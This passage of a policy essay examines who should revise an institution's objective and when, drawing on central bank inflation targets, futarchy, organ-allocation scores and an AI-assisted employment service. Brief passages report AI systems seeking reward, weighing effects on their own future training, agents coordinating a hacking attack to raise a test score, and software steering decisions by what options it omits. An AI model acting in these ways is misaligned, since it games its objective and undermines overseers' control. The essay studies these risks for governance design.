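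Inflation was in the upper half of the target range and rising. The Bank's projections implied raising interest rates by another 1.5 percentage points to bring it back to the middle, and ministers did not want that. According to *Raising the inflation target….in 2002* (2016), a post on Croaking Cassandra, a blog by a former senior manager at the Bank, staff wrote in papers for the negotiation that there was little to gain from a higher target. Lars Svensson, an academic whom the government had earlier asked to review monetary policy, had also warned that raising the target without good reason could damage its credibility.

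The government appointed Alan Bollard, the head of the Treasury, and the range became 1–3%. This was narrower than before, but its midpoint rose from 1.5% to 2%, so the Bank no longer had to tighten as much. New Zealand Treasury's *Treasury Advice On RBNZ Policy Targets Agreement* (2002) shows that Bollard's department had recommended an average of about 2% the month before, give or take a percentage point. The Treasury had a decent argument, since inflation had averaged 2% for ten years. Bollard also resisted the prime minister, who wanted a midpoint of 2.5%. Still, the head of a department that had advised on the target then took a job in which he would be judged against it. A rule for amending objectives should prevent that, even when the people involved are honest.

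Within about a year, the Bank had cut interest rates by 0.75 percentage points, which it later had to reverse, and underlying inflation went above 3%. According to Croaking Cassandra, the mistake would have been "a little harder" to make under the old agreement. That is a modest claim from a participant who disliked the change, and it seems about right.

After that, governments added purposes. A 2018 agreement required the Bank to support maximum sustainable employment as well as stable prices, and the law soon did too. The law also gave monetary policy decisions to a committee, and from 2019 the minister issued the committee's *remit* instead of negotiating an agreement with the Governor. In 2021, when house prices were rising fast, the government told the committee to assess how its decisions affected them. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*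 records both changes and shows that the house-price duty moved to a less prominent document two years later.

In December 2023, after more than two years of inflation above 3%, a new government removed the employment objective. The minister consulted the Bank, whose chair called the change consistent with its past advice (Reserve Bank of New Zealand, 2023). The inflation target stayed at 1–3%, so it was no easier to meet, but people lost a second standard by which to judge the Bank. The change may have been smaller than either side suggested. New Zealand Treasury's *Options for the Removing the “Dual Mandate” and Other Changes* (2023) advised that the labour market would stay relevant to the Bank's decisions with or without the objective. The 2023 remit is still in force.

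### Banks that define their own target

The European Central Bank (ECB) has more freedom over its goal than any of these. A treaty makes price stability its main objective but doesn't define it. The ECB's Governing Council, made up of the ECB's board and the heads of the national central banks, defined it in 1998 as inflation below 2%. European governments could change that number only by amending the treaty, which requires every member state to agree.

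The Council has reviewed its definition three times. In 2003, after three years of inflation slightly above 2%, it changed the aim to "below, but close to, 2%". This kept the ceiling but ruled out very low inflation. In 2021, after inflation had been too low for most of a decade, the Council adopted a target of 2% and treated inflation above or below it as equally undesirable. In 2025, with inflation back near 2%, it kept that target.

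A 1977 law directs the US Federal Reserve to promote maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates. Congress has never set a numerical target for stable prices, and the Fed chose 2% inflation itself in January 2012. In 2020, after years of inflation mostly below 2%, it began aiming for 2% on average, which meant it would usually follow periods of low inflation by aiming for slightly higher inflation for a time. In 2025, after more than four years of inflation above 2%, it dropped the averaging.

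Around 2020, the Fed and the ECB committed themselves to higher inflation than they had been achieving, even though a target of 1.5% would have been easier to meet. That counts against the simplest fear about letting an optimizer define its own goal, which is that it will choose an easy one.

A target that an institution sets for itself can also become harder to miss without the number changing. The Fed never said over how many years it would average inflation, so when inflation reached about 7% in 2022, nobody could point to a date on which it had broken its own rule. *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces* (Kedia, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, blames the framework's reliance on the committee's judgment and complains that the 2025 review did little more than revisit the framework's wording. Cato has long wanted the Fed to follow a formula, and economists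 still argue over how much the 2020 wording contributed to the inflation.

Canada requires both sides to agree. Its government and central bank review their joint agreement every five years, and it has aimed at 2% since 1995. Inflation passed 8% in 2022, but the target stayed where it was, and in the latest review its level "isn't on the table", in the words of Kozicki (2026), in *Canada’s monetary policy framework in a world of supply-driven trade-offs*. (They have since renewed it to the end of 2031, according to Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*.)

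### Who asked for easier targets

The table sets out the main changes outside Canada, with the ECB's decision in 2025 to leave its target alone.

| Change | Who wanted it | Was the bank missing the old target? | Was the new one easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand 1996: 0–2% to 0–3% | Government | Yes, too high | Yes |
| New Zealand 2002: 0–3% to 1–3% | Government | No, but inflation was rising | Yes, for a bank with inflation near the top |
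| Britain 2003: 2.5% to 2% on another index | Government | Slightly too high | Yes at first, then slightly |
| Euro area 2003: "close to" added to "below 2%" | The bank | Slightly too high | No |
| United States 2012: first number, 2% | The bank | There was no number | No |
| New Zealand 2018: employment added | Government | No | No, but harder to judge |
| United States 2020: 2% on average | The bank | Yes, too low | No, but harder to judge |
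| Euro area 2021: plain 2% | The bank | Yes, too low | No |
| New Zealand 2023: employment removed | Government, with the bank's support | Yes, too high | Not on inflation |
| United States 2025: averaging dropped | The bank | Yes, too high | Little change |
| Euro area 2025: 2% kept | The bank | No | No change |

All three changes that clearly made the inflation target easier came from governments. In two cases inflation was already above the target, and in the third the bank was about to raise interest rates to keep inflation from exceeding it. The central bankers had not asked for any of these changes. Brash preferred the stricter range even though he could have lost his job for missing it.

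These cases are few and hardly independent, since the same small group of economists advised several of the countries. Governors may also have reasons to sound tougher than they are. Even so, the pattern is nearly the opposite of what happened when American training centres and German employment offices had a say in their own figures. Governments often choose central bankers for their dislike of inflation, and central bankers' reputation among other economists depends on controlling it. Managers of an employment service have no comparable group of peers who would respect them more for defining "job-ready" strictly.

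Few statistical studies examine how inflation targets are set. Horváth and Matějů, in *How are Inflation Targets Set*, combined official documents with their own questionnaire for 19 countries and found that countries with higher and more variable inflation set higher targets. Governments may be fitting the target to their performance, or they may be prudent, since a country with 9% inflation couldn't credibly promise 2% within a few months. The correlation is consistent with both explanations. The researchers' own summary, VoxEU's *How are inflation targets set*, reports that neither the bank's independence nor the party in power helped to explain the targets. They suspect this is because nearly all banks with inflation targets are already independent, which leaves little to compare. Niedźwiedzińska (2020), in *Inflation Targets*, returned to the question nine years after their article appeared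 and knew of no other analysis in between.

### When to delegate at all

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, sets conditions for when a democracy may hand decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. The legislature must be able to state the goal clearly enough to check whether the agency is meeting it, and people's views about that goal must be fairly settled. Politicians must have trouble committing themselves to the goal, since otherwise they could do the job themselves. There must be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency must also not have to make big choices about the distribution of wealth or power, or about society's values.

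Controlling inflation meets these conditions fairly well. It meets the condition on distribution least well, because changing interest rates moves money between savers and borrowers. Debelle accepts this, and adds that buying assets to stimulate the economy may have made such effects larger. He argues that unemployment affects the distribution of income more than interest rates do, which is true but doesn't make the choice less political.

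The employment service does much worse by Tucker's standard. People disagree about whether it should favour quick jobs or lasting ones. Its best tool, a better caseworker, changes results by only a couple of percentage points. Above all, it distributes help directly. If it counts a placement as one and a half when the person has been out of work for a year, it is judging who deserves a caseworker's time. The legislature can leave the scheduling of appointments to the service, but it should set that weight itself.

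The obvious objection is that elected governments also want easy targets. The theory of inflation bias assumes this, and the three easier targets in the table support it. Governments also have a financial motive. In Debelle and Fischer's model, the part of government that spends money likes inflation because printing money helps pay for spending, and society is generally worse off if that part of government can force the central bank to cover a deficit.

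The objection is even stronger for an employment service. In Britain in 2003, the minister and the Governor wanted different things, and the Governor said so in public. But if the minister responsible for the employment service faces an election with a placement rate of 52%, a definition that raises the rate to 59.4% suits the minister as much as the managers. Requiring both the minister and the managers to sign, as Canada does with its minister and Governor, would protect nobody, because a joint agreement works only when the two sides have some reason to disagree.

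A partial solution is to let the legislature as a whole set the target instead of the minister, since opposition members at least have a reason to ask why the rate jumped. Fixing the target in statute would go further, but a determined majority can change a statute without much difficulty. New Zealand added employment to its central bank's legal objectives and removed it within about five years. Neither solution helps much if an easier target suits every party.

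### What carries over to an AI-assisted agency

The British Treasury's arithmetic is the most useful thing to copy. Whoever changes the measure should publish the old and new figures side by side and calculate an equally demanding target. Suppose the legislature agrees that 1,500 clients are too ill to be counted. The old target required 800 more people in work. Of the 8,500 clients who remain, 5,050 already have jobs, so an equally demanding target is 5,850 out of 8,500, or 68.8%. Adding the 7.4-point gap between the old and new measures to the old target gives 67.4%, which requires only 680 more. If the target stays at 60%, the service has to place only 50 more people. The legislature may have good reasons to choose the lowest target, but it should know that doing so excuses the service from 750 placements.

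The open letter is also worth copying. Explaining a miss in public is uncomfortable, but it gives a Governor an alternative to asking for a new target, so a demanding target can stay in place after a bad year. The head of the employment service could likewise be required to write to the legislature whenever the rate is more than five points below target, giving the reasons, a plan and a date for getting back to target.

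The case for keeping the target fixed is weaker for an employment service than for a central bank. Inflation targets work partly because people who set wages and prices believe in them, so every change risks weakening that belief. Employers don't base their hiring on the employment service's target, but the service's managers do pay attention to it. If the legislature has twice lowered the target after managers missed it, they will expect it to do so again and may not try as hard.

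The employment service is harder to govern than a central bank, partly because it records its own placements. A separate office collects the prices used to measure inflation, so a central bank can do little to change the inflation figure except by influencing the economy.

The other difference is in the instruments. A central bank's main instrument is a public interest rate, set by a vote of named people. Since May 2026, New Zealand has published how each member voted, according to MPA's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand reforms Monetary Policy Committee Charter* (2026). The employment service's instruments include its training label, weights and thresholds, so a legislature that let the service set them as freely as a central bank sets interest rates would also let it set much of its own goal.

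The legislature also could not count on the optimizer to object. King and Brash spoke out against easier targets partly because they were publicly accountable for the results. An AI system has no career to protect, and it may be a reward-seeker of the kind Højmark and colleagues found. If the software drafts the case for a new definition of "job-ready", the legislature should not expect it to add, as King did, that the change could look like moving the goalposts.

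## Voters, affected people, experts and AI developers as amending bodies

A narrower definition of "job-ready" would suit both the managers of the employment service and the minister above them, so the legislature has reason not to let either control the definition. It could keep that power itself or give it to voters, the service's clients, a committee of experts, the company that supplies the AI model or, in principle, the model itself.

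### Voters set the goal and traders pick the policy

Voters have the best claim to say what a public body is for, since they pay for it and live with the results. They are much less able to judge which policies will work. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2000) proposes a system of government based on that difference, which he calls *futarchy*. Elected representatives would define national welfare and oversee its measurement after the fact, while speculators would bet on which policies will raise it. Hanson argues in *Futarchy* that bad policies cause much of the gap between rich and poor nations, and points out that many of the poor nations are democracies.

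The representatives' measure, GDP+, is national output adjusted for whatever else they decide to count. Traders buy and sell an asset whose value depends on GDP+. If GDP+ turns out to be 0.127, a holder can exchange each unit of the asset for 0.127 shares in, say, an index fund. To test a policy, the government opens two markets in this asset. Trades in the first stand only if the government adopts the policy, and trades in the second stand only if it does not. If the price is clearly higher in the first market, the government adopts the policy. Representatives revise GDP+ by passing a bill, which can also name the agencies that fill in the details.

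*Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* also suggests narrower measures for single areas of policy, such as regional welfare for decisions about stadiums. An asset for the employment service could pay out its placement rate. Suppose somebody then proposes to exclude the 1,500 "not job-ready" clients from that rate. Traders would correctly price the asset at about 0.594 if the proposal passes and 0.52 if it fails, so the market would approve the change even though it finds nobody a job. Futarchy avoids this only if the market cannot change how the measure is defined, so it needs a good amending body even more than an ordinary agency does.

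It also needs a rule for bets still open when the definition changes. If the new definition settles them, a trader can profit by lobbying for a definition that is easier to meet, much as the standard agent in reward-tampering research gains by changing its reward function. If the old definition settles them, somebody has to keep collecting a statistic that the legislature has abandoned.

A more basic objection is that whoever drafts the measure holds the real power. A footnote in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* suggests counting any person anywhere at 10% of a citizen, and allies and likely migrants at 50%. Consider a policy that gains citizens $100 million and costs people abroad $800 million. At a weight of 10%, the foreign loss counts as $80 million and the policy passes, but at 15% it counts as $120 million and the policy fails. Few voters would hear about such a change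 in the weight, and those who did could not vote on it separately from their representatives' other positions. The economist Tyler Cowen has also objected that values and beliefs do not separate so easily. The "job-ready" proposal is a fair example, since it mixes a claim about who can work with a view about whom the service is for.

No country governs itself by futarchy, but legislatures do revise measures, slowly, through ordinary legislation. It took 18 years for a law to lengthen the follow-up period in the American job-training programme.

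### Patients and doctors in organ allocation

Organ transplantation is probably the best working example of affected people and experts sharing control of a scoring formula. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network decides how computers rank patients for each donated organ. Since March 2023, it has given each patient waiting for a lung a score of up to 100 points.

| What earns points | Maximum |
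|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 25 |
| Expected survival after the transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Traits that make a match hard to find, such as blood type and height | 15 |
| Ease of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |
| Having once donated an organ | 5 |

To help choose these weights, the network asked patients, relatives and professionals to compare the goals two at a time, and analysts simulated what different weights would do. A committee then drafted a proposal, the network published it for comment, and the board voted on it. The federal rule that governs the network gives about half of the board's seats to transplant doctors and at least a quarter to patients, donors and their families.

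Within months, the network found that patients with blood type O, who can take lungs only from type O donors, were receiving transplants less often than before. It raised their points in September 2023, little more than six months after the new score began. It could do this because the weights were public and it was already counting transplants by blood type.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the affected people want different things, and some of them can go to court. When the transplant network changed its rules to send livers further from the donor's hospital, several hospitals that expected to receive fewer sued. A patient too ill to answer a consultation has no such means of being heard. Doctors on the board know things that nobody else does, but the rules they write also affect how many organs their own hospitals receive.

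Experts can also produce a bad formula. Since 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the British transplant service, has offered many donated livers according to a *transplant benefit score*. The score estimates how long a patient would survive over the next five years with the liver, minus how long they would survive without it. The seemingly technical five-year limit matters a great deal for young patients.

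Suppose a woman of 25 would live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, a gain of 1.3 years. A man of 60 would live 2 of those years without a transplant and 4.5 with one, a gain of 2.5. The formula counts only those five years, so he ranks higher, even though over 25 years a transplant might give her 15 extra years and him eight.

In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on younger patients who had waited a long time under the score. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the paper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. The transplant service defended the scheme by saying it had reduced deaths on the waiting list. That may well be true, but a formula can save lives overall and still treat one group badly. A year later, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and colleagues were still criticising the five-year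 limit. Replacing a prediction model takes more work than raising the points for a blood type, so the contrast with the American network is not entirely fair. Still, the British case shows that when specialists choose how far ahead a model forecasts, they can also decide how much young patients' lives count.

The employment service could let its clients decide similar questions. Suppose an hour with a caseworker raises a long-term jobseeker's chance of work by 4 percentage points and a recent jobseeker's by 5. With the present weight of 1.5, the long-term jobseeker's gain counts as 6, so she gets the hour. With a weight of 1.2, it would count as 4.8, and the recent jobseeker would get the hour instead. Clients can have a view about who should get the hour without understanding the software.

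But volunteers for such a panel would tend to be confident and well organised, and the 1,500 clients whom managers want to exclude are probably neither. Even a panel of 12 chosen by lot would have a 14% chance of including none of these clients, so the service would do better to reserve seats for them.

### Companies that write the model's instructions

A service that uses a general-purpose language model inherits instructions written by the model's developer. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, OpenAI publishes a *Model Spec* for its own models, and Microsoft released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. Each company decides what its document contains and when to change it, and no customer or legislature has a vote.

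Developers can justify a role in revising the objective partly by what they know. They see how a model behaves across millions of conversations, and they can correct a dangerous instruction in days. But they also earn money from the model, and a revision that suits most of their customers may suit an employment service badly. For instance, if a developer tells its model to be more encouraging, the action plans it drafts may overstate clients' prospects.

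Microsoft sought public comment on its draft code of conduct before training models on it, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. After the consultation, it planned to publish a revised version towards the end of 2026 and to develop models by it from 2027. The code's overriding aim is that people keep meaningful control of AI. However, *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the code covers only Microsoft's own models, not those it hosts for other companies. An agency that rents another developer's model through Microsoft therefore has to read that developer's document instead.

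In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Only about half of what the public wanted overlapped with Anthropic's own rules at the time. Anthropic went further than a consultation and trained a model on the public's rules. That model did as well on tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's rules, and showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Ordinary people can apparently write workable rules without making the model less capable, although Anthropic's researchers had to merge and reword the proposals before training.

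In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers from its models, and compared their rankings with its *Model Spec*. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they did not, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined others. In both experiments, the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers, so the participants gave useful advice but did not become part of the amending body.

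Outside checks are also limited. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Fortune that coordination between AI companies would mean telling third parties how capable their models are. Such disclosure could help outsiders judge how dangerous a model is, but would not tell them who had rewritten its instructions. Commercial trackers monitor companies' published wording. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) logs a 2 September update to Microsoft's main page on responsible AI that changed three sentences, mostly to link to a newer annual report. These trackers are good at catching edits to a public page, but cannot detect a change in training that the company never described there.

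The agency therefore has to protect itself through its contract and its own tests. The contract can require notice of any change to the model or its governing document, and let the agency keep using the old version while it checks the new one. It should also let the agency end the contract without penalty. A single employment service may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, but a government that buys for all its agencies probably has enough.

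To test for unannounced changes, the service can have the model redraft the action plans for a fixed set of finished cases every week. If a change affects one plan in 20, a set of 20 cases has a 64% chance of including at least one affected plan, and a set of 100 has a chance of over 99%. A language model's answers vary even when nothing has changed, so the service must first measure how much the plans normally differ.

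### Asking the model itself

Anthropic has gone furthest in asking models for their views. It says it collected comments on the constitution from several Claude models and made some changes in response. In February 2026, after retiring Claude Opus 3, Anthropic held a "retirement interview" to learn the model's preferences. Its answers included a wish to keep publishing its reflections, and Anthropic set up a blog for it.

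Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, recounts that interview with alarm. He objects that Anthropic trains Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain, then takes the model's expressions of uncertainty as a sign that the question is open. He runs a competing business, so he is hardly neutral, and his main subject is consciousness. But the circularity he describes also affects amendments. If a company trains a model on a document and then asks the model whether the document is good, a favourable answer mostly shows that the training worked.

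This objection is much stronger against a model's approval than against its specific criticisms. Suppose the employment service's software reports that one rule requires monthly appointments for every client while another cancels appointments for clients on sick leave. A lawyer can check the two rules in five minutes, regardless of why the software flagged them. A model that has processed thousands of cases may find contradictions and odd results that no committee would have time to look for, which is a good reason to request its comments and publish them.

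A vote cast by the software would count whether or not anybody could verify the reason behind it. The software's score depends on the definition it would be voting on, and at least one model has occasionally considered the effect on its own future training when deciding what to do. Nobody can vote a model out of office if it decides badly.

It is also unclear how many votes AI agents would have. Suleyman describes an incident in which roughly 1,200 agents, told to maximize their score on a test, exchanged more than 70,000 messages to coordinate a hacking attack. Agents built on the same model may agree because they share a flaw. Giving each agent a vote would increase that flaw's influence on the result, and even a single shared vote would decide the outcome whenever the human members were evenly split.

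### Authority without a vote

Software can govern even without a vote. *The Chancellor Trap* illustrates this with the history of imperial China. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep all executive power for himself. The paperwork soon became too much for one person, so a group of secretaries began attaching a slip with a draft reply to each document. The emperor could still write his own reply, but he tended to approve their drafts because rejecting one meant working out the answer himself.

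Under the earlier Tang dynasty, palace eunuchs gained similar power without writing anything. They started as messengers, then came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. If news of a famine reached him after he had approved a military campaign, it could not affect the decision.

Suppose the employment service asks its software for three ways to improve the placement measure. The software returns three options: exclude the 1,500 clients, exclude only those with a medical certificate, or exclude anybody who has missed two appointments. The legislature may choose freely among these, but all three remove people from the count. The list doesn't include leaving the measure alone or counting only jobs that last a year. *The Chancellor Trap* recommends keeping a record of what a system retrieved and left out, with the reason, so that reviewers can look for a pattern in the omissions. This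 record would show options the software found and dropped, but not those it never found, so somebody outside the service must be able to add options.

The statistical evidence for this argument is weaker than the historical evidence. Across ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, years that followed an improvement in online public services were less likely to have a publicly recorded AI failure. The data can't show whether efficient administrations have fewer failures or hide them. The main estimate also isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the version that is depends on only six countries. A much better reason to watch the drafter is that busy people sign what is put in front of them.

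### Splitting the power by part of the objective

None of the candidates is good enough at everything to control the whole objective.

| Candidate | Knowledge | Stake in the result | Accountability | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Know what they want, rarely the details | Spread thinly over everybody | Answer to nobody, but bear the result | Years |
| Legislature | Can call experts, but depends on briefings | May want good news before an election | Voters can remove members | Months to years |
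| Affected people | Know what the decisions do to them | Large, and they often disagree | Weak, unless somebody can replace the panel | Months |
| Expert committee | Best on methods and evidence | Professional, sometimes financial | To whoever appoints it | Months, sometimes years |
| AI developer | Best on the model, poor on local needs | Commercial | To owners, customers and regulators | Days to weeks |
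| AI system | Wide, but hard to verify | Its score may depend on the answer | None of its own | Seconds |

The fastest candidates are also the least accountable to the public. However, one body does not have to make every change, and different parts of an objective call for different qualities in whoever revises them. The employment service's purpose is a choice about values and should change rarely, so the legislature can take a year over it. The weight for long-term unemployment also involves values, but clients know things about it that legislators do not. A panel with seats reserved for clients could propose the weight, and the legislature could confirm it. Experts are the best judges of whether a training label matches the purpose, but they should have to refer any hidden choice about values, such as the five-year limit in the liver score, back to the legislature.

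The developer should be able to fix a security fault in its model immediately, but should have no authority over whom the service counts or helps first. The software can comment on either kind of change.

Splitting the power also makes it harder for one interest to get everything it wants. Managers who hoped to exclude the 1,500 clients would have to convince both a legislature and a panel that includes some of those clients. But the split causes delay and much argument about which body controls which part.

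A more serious difficulty is that the parts depend on one another. If the panel agreed to exclude the 1,500 clients, the legislature's 60% target would become far easier to meet, even though no legislator had voted to lower it. The legislature should therefore reconsider the target before any change to who counts takes effect.

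## When the objective may be changed

Even a legislature with full authority over the employment service's target can change it at a bad moment. The pressure for a new definition will be strongest just before the annual results, when everybody can see which definition would improve them. Rules about timing can reduce that pressure. A legislature can review the objective on fixed dates, forbid an easier target while the service is missing its current one, list the events that justify an early change, require a waiting period before changes take effect, and allow emergency changes that expire.

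### Fixed review dates

Holding reviews on a fixed five-year schedule prevents anyone from calling one because they expect bad results, and means that no one has to admit failure by asking for one. But a fault discovered at a random time will wait two and a half years on average for the next review.

Canada's government and central bank began preparing for the 2026 renewal of the Bank's mandate in 2024, when the Bank asked economists what it should study. On 26 August 2025 its Governor, Tiff Macklem, announced that the review would not reconsider the 2% inflation target. His speech, the Bank of Canada's *flexible inflation targeting in a shock prone world* (2025), acknowledges that reviews since 1995 had repeatedly considered higher and lower targets. This time he thought questioning the target would do harm, because the 2022 surge in prices had shown how much Canadians dislike inflation,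 and a familiar target had helped keep their long-term expectations steady. "Now is not the time to question the target," he said. Mukherjee reported for Reuters that Macklem had not previously said the target would stay. Macklem later repeated the commitment while promising a "fresh look" at how the Bank conducts policy, according to Advisor.ca's *Bank of Canada inflation target won’t change in 2026 mandate review*.

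Instead, the Bank asked how to respond to supply shocks, such as wars and tariffs, that raise prices by making goods scarcer. It also asked how best to measure *core inflation*, which excludes or gives less weight to the most volatile prices, and how interest rates affect housing.

Bank of Canada staff met members of the public in 11 cities and consulted unions, businesses, pension funds and community groups. *Consulting with Canadians on the monetary policy framework*, the Bank's June 2026 summary, describes strong support for the 2% target. Many of those consulted warned that raising the target soon after a period of high inflation could badly damage the Bank's credibility. Labour groups wanted the Bank to aim for high employment as well as low inflation, while others wanted the agreement to put less emphasis on employment than it had since 2021. In the public meetings, people were willing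 to accept inflation slightly above 2% if it kept businesses open and people in work.

Inflation was within the Bank's permitted range of 1% to 3% when Macklem ruled out a new target, but by September 2026 it was 3.1%. The Bank raised its interest rate to 2.5% on 28 October, its first increase in more than three years, according to The Canadian Press' *Bank of Canada keeps 2% inflation target in mandate renewal* (2026). On 5 November, the Bank and the government renewed the 2% target for January 2027 to December 2031. In their joint statement, the government and the Bank of Canada (2026) agreed that monetary policy can best help Canadians by keeping inflation low, stable and predictable.

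The public should have received the explanation before the renewal, but it came afterwards. The day after the renewal, the Bank of Canada still described its report on the research as forthcoming. Some individual staff papers were already available, but the Bank's leaders did not set out their main findings until 24 November, in the Bank's *2027-2031 Monetary Policy Framework* (2026). That was 19 days after the renewal, too late for anybody who disagreed with the findings to influence the agreement.

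### Who writes the questions

The Bank of Canada is the optimizer in this case, because people judge it by the inflation rate. It also had a large part in setting the agenda, since it chose the questions, did much of the research, ran the consultation and summarized the answers.

The Bank did not use this influence to get an easier target. Raising the target to 3% in November would have cut September's miss from 1.1 percentage points to 0.1. Macklem had spoken against any change 14 months earlier, before he could know the Bank would be missing its target when the agreement came up for renewal. Rejecting an easier target in advance is a better reason to trust an optimizer than rejecting one after a good year.

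But excluding a question protects the existing target, whether it is hard or easy. Suppose the employment service had obtained its narrower definition of "job-ready" in 2025. Its director could announce that the definition had served the country well and that the next review would look at appointment scheduling. The legislature would still have the right to change the definition, but it would have no research on the alternatives. A Canadian minister who wanted to consider the labour groups' proposal in October 2026 would have had much the same difficulty, because none of the Bank's three questions was about its goals.

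An employment service does not have Macklem's excuse, because it has no inflation expectations to protect. Its legislature should write the questions for each review, give any question about the target to researchers outside the service, and publish their findings before it votes.

### No easier target during a miss

Canada chose to keep its target while missing it, but a legislature can make this a rule. The Federal Reserve's new chair, Kevin Warsh, adopted something close to such a rule on 17 June 2026, three weeks into the job. He announced five task forces to review the Fed's work, including one on its approach to inflation and one on data. A reporter asked whether the task forces would reconsider the 2% goal. According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026), Warsh replied that he saw no reason to revisit it "until we have reestablished our commitment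 and ability to deliver" on it. The typical forecast among his colleagues was 3.6% inflation in 2026.

There is a sound argument for changing an institution's objective only after the institution has met it. If the target is made easier after a failure, nobody learns whether the institution could have met the original. An institution that has already met its target has less to gain from a change, so its reasons for wanting one are easier to believe.

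However, Warsh left open how the Fed measures inflation, which he listed among the questions for the inflation task force. *Trimmed Mean as a Core Inflation Measure* (Cloud Y, 2026) reports that his endorsement had brought new attention to the *trimmed mean*, which discards the largest and smallest price changes before taking an average. If a household spends equal amounts on five things, and their prices rise by 0%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 9%, ordinary inflation is 3%. Without the highest and lowest fifths, it is 2%, so a central bank with a 2% target would go from missing it by a percentage point to meeting it exactly.

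A ban on changing only the number would still allow a central bank to apply the 2% goal to a trimmed measure of inflation. Warsh did not propose this, and there are good reasons to look at a trimmed measure when forecasting. But Wynne (2026), in *Core inflation communication in practice*, found that central banks now mention core inflation more often and use a wider variety of measures for it, so a bank that wanted to switch would have more to choose from.

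Canada has a better safeguard, because, as Macklem stressed, its 2% inflation target applies only to the full consumer price index. On 24 November he announced that the Bank of Canada's preferred core measures would be a trimmed mean and an older index that leaves out eight volatile components. Wong (2026), in *Bank of Canada To Hike Rates After Changing Preferred Inflation Measure*, complains that policymakers sometimes change how inflation is measured instead of controlling it. That is a little unfair, because the new core measures cannot turn a missed target into a success. They can still confuse people, and Macklem admitted that investors had sometimes felt the Bank was "moving the inflation goalposts" when it changed which core measures it emphasized, according to The Canadian Press' *Macklem admits Bank of Canada offered mixed messaging on core inflation* (2026).

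The American review has yet to show how it will handle the matter. *Academics and CEOs dominate Fed advisory boards* (Halaschak, 2026) describes task forces made up mostly of academics and chief executives, with support from Fed staff. Warsh expected to hear their first ideas in the autumn and hoped that most would finish by the end of the year. On 28 October he reported no findings from them (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). By then inflation had been above the goal for close to six years. He did announce that one of the Fed's eight meetings in 2027 would be devoted to strategy, with no vote on interest rates, and that he expected two such meetings in 2028. This gives policymakers a regular time to discuss the framework without also having to decide how to respond to the latest inflation figures.

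For the employment service, a ban on easing the objective should cover the measure, the people it counts and the target level together, but it need not block every change. If 1,500 clients really are too ill to work, the legislature can remove them from the count while the service is missing its target, provided it also raises the target to 68.8%, which would be equally demanding.

### When the target itself is wrong

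An institution may miss a target because the target is wrong. If the rules forbid easing a target while the institution is missing it, the wrong target stays in place for as long as it keeps causing misses.

The long argument over the 2% inflation target shows how awkward it can be to change an objective. In 2010 Olivier Blanchard, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, and his colleagues Giovanni Dell'Ariccia and Paolo Mauro suggested in *Rethinking Macroeconomic Policy*, more as a question than a firm recommendation, that central banks might do better to aim for 4%. In normal times, a central bank's interest rate is roughly the inflation rate plus a real return for lenders. If that return is 2%, a 2% inflation target gives an interest rate of 4%, and a 4% target gives 6%. The Fed had just cut its rate by about five points in the financial crisis. A cut of that size would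 have taken a 6% rate down to about 1%, but a 4% rate would have reached zero with about a point still to cut.

Inflation was below 2% in most rich countries in 2010, so a 4% target would have been harder to meet and the ban would have allowed it. Blanchard argued for a 3% target in the *Financial Times* in November 2022, when American inflation was above 7%. The ban would have blocked that change because a higher target would have been easier to meet. The case for more room to cut interest rates was as strong in 2022 as in 2010, but a central bank had more to gain by accepting it in 2022.

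A legislature therefore needs a way to tell whether an institution missed its target because the target was wrong or because the institution performed poorly. The best way available is probably to compare it with similar institutions. If the employment service places 52% of its clients, a 60% target was probably too ambitious if neighbouring services with similar clients and local economies place 51%, but not if they place 59%. The ban could lapse after, say, three years of misses if an outside reviewer finds that a competent service would also have missed the target. Three years is a guess, but without a limit a service could spend a decade pursuing an impossible target.

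This exception has a weakness, because neighbouring services may share a fault. If every service in the region buys its software from one supplier, they may all neglect the same clients, and the comparison will make the target look too high.

### Stated conditions for an early change

Some events can't wait for the next review. A legislature can name them in advance, while it doesn't yet know whom they will help.

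Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 set a target of cutting greenhouse gas emissions to 80% below their 1990 level by 2050. A minister could change the percentage with Parliament's approval, but only if significant developments in climate science, or in European or international law or policy, made it appropriate. There were also technical exceptions, such as adding a new gas to the total. The minister first had to obtain advice from the independent Climate Change Committee, and had to publish reasons for departing from it.

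The list of grounds for changing the target includes neither the cost of meeting it nor the likelihood of missing it. Ministers used their power to change the target in 2019, after new scientific evidence and the Paris climate agreement, and raised it from 80% to 100%.

The Act also has stricter rules for its shorter-term limits, which cap emissions over five-year periods. Once a period has begun, ministers can alter its limit only because of significant changes since then. After the period has ended, they can't alter it at all. An employment service could adopt the same rules. The legislature might be allowed to revise next year's definition fairly freely, this year's only for a listed reason, and last year's not at all.

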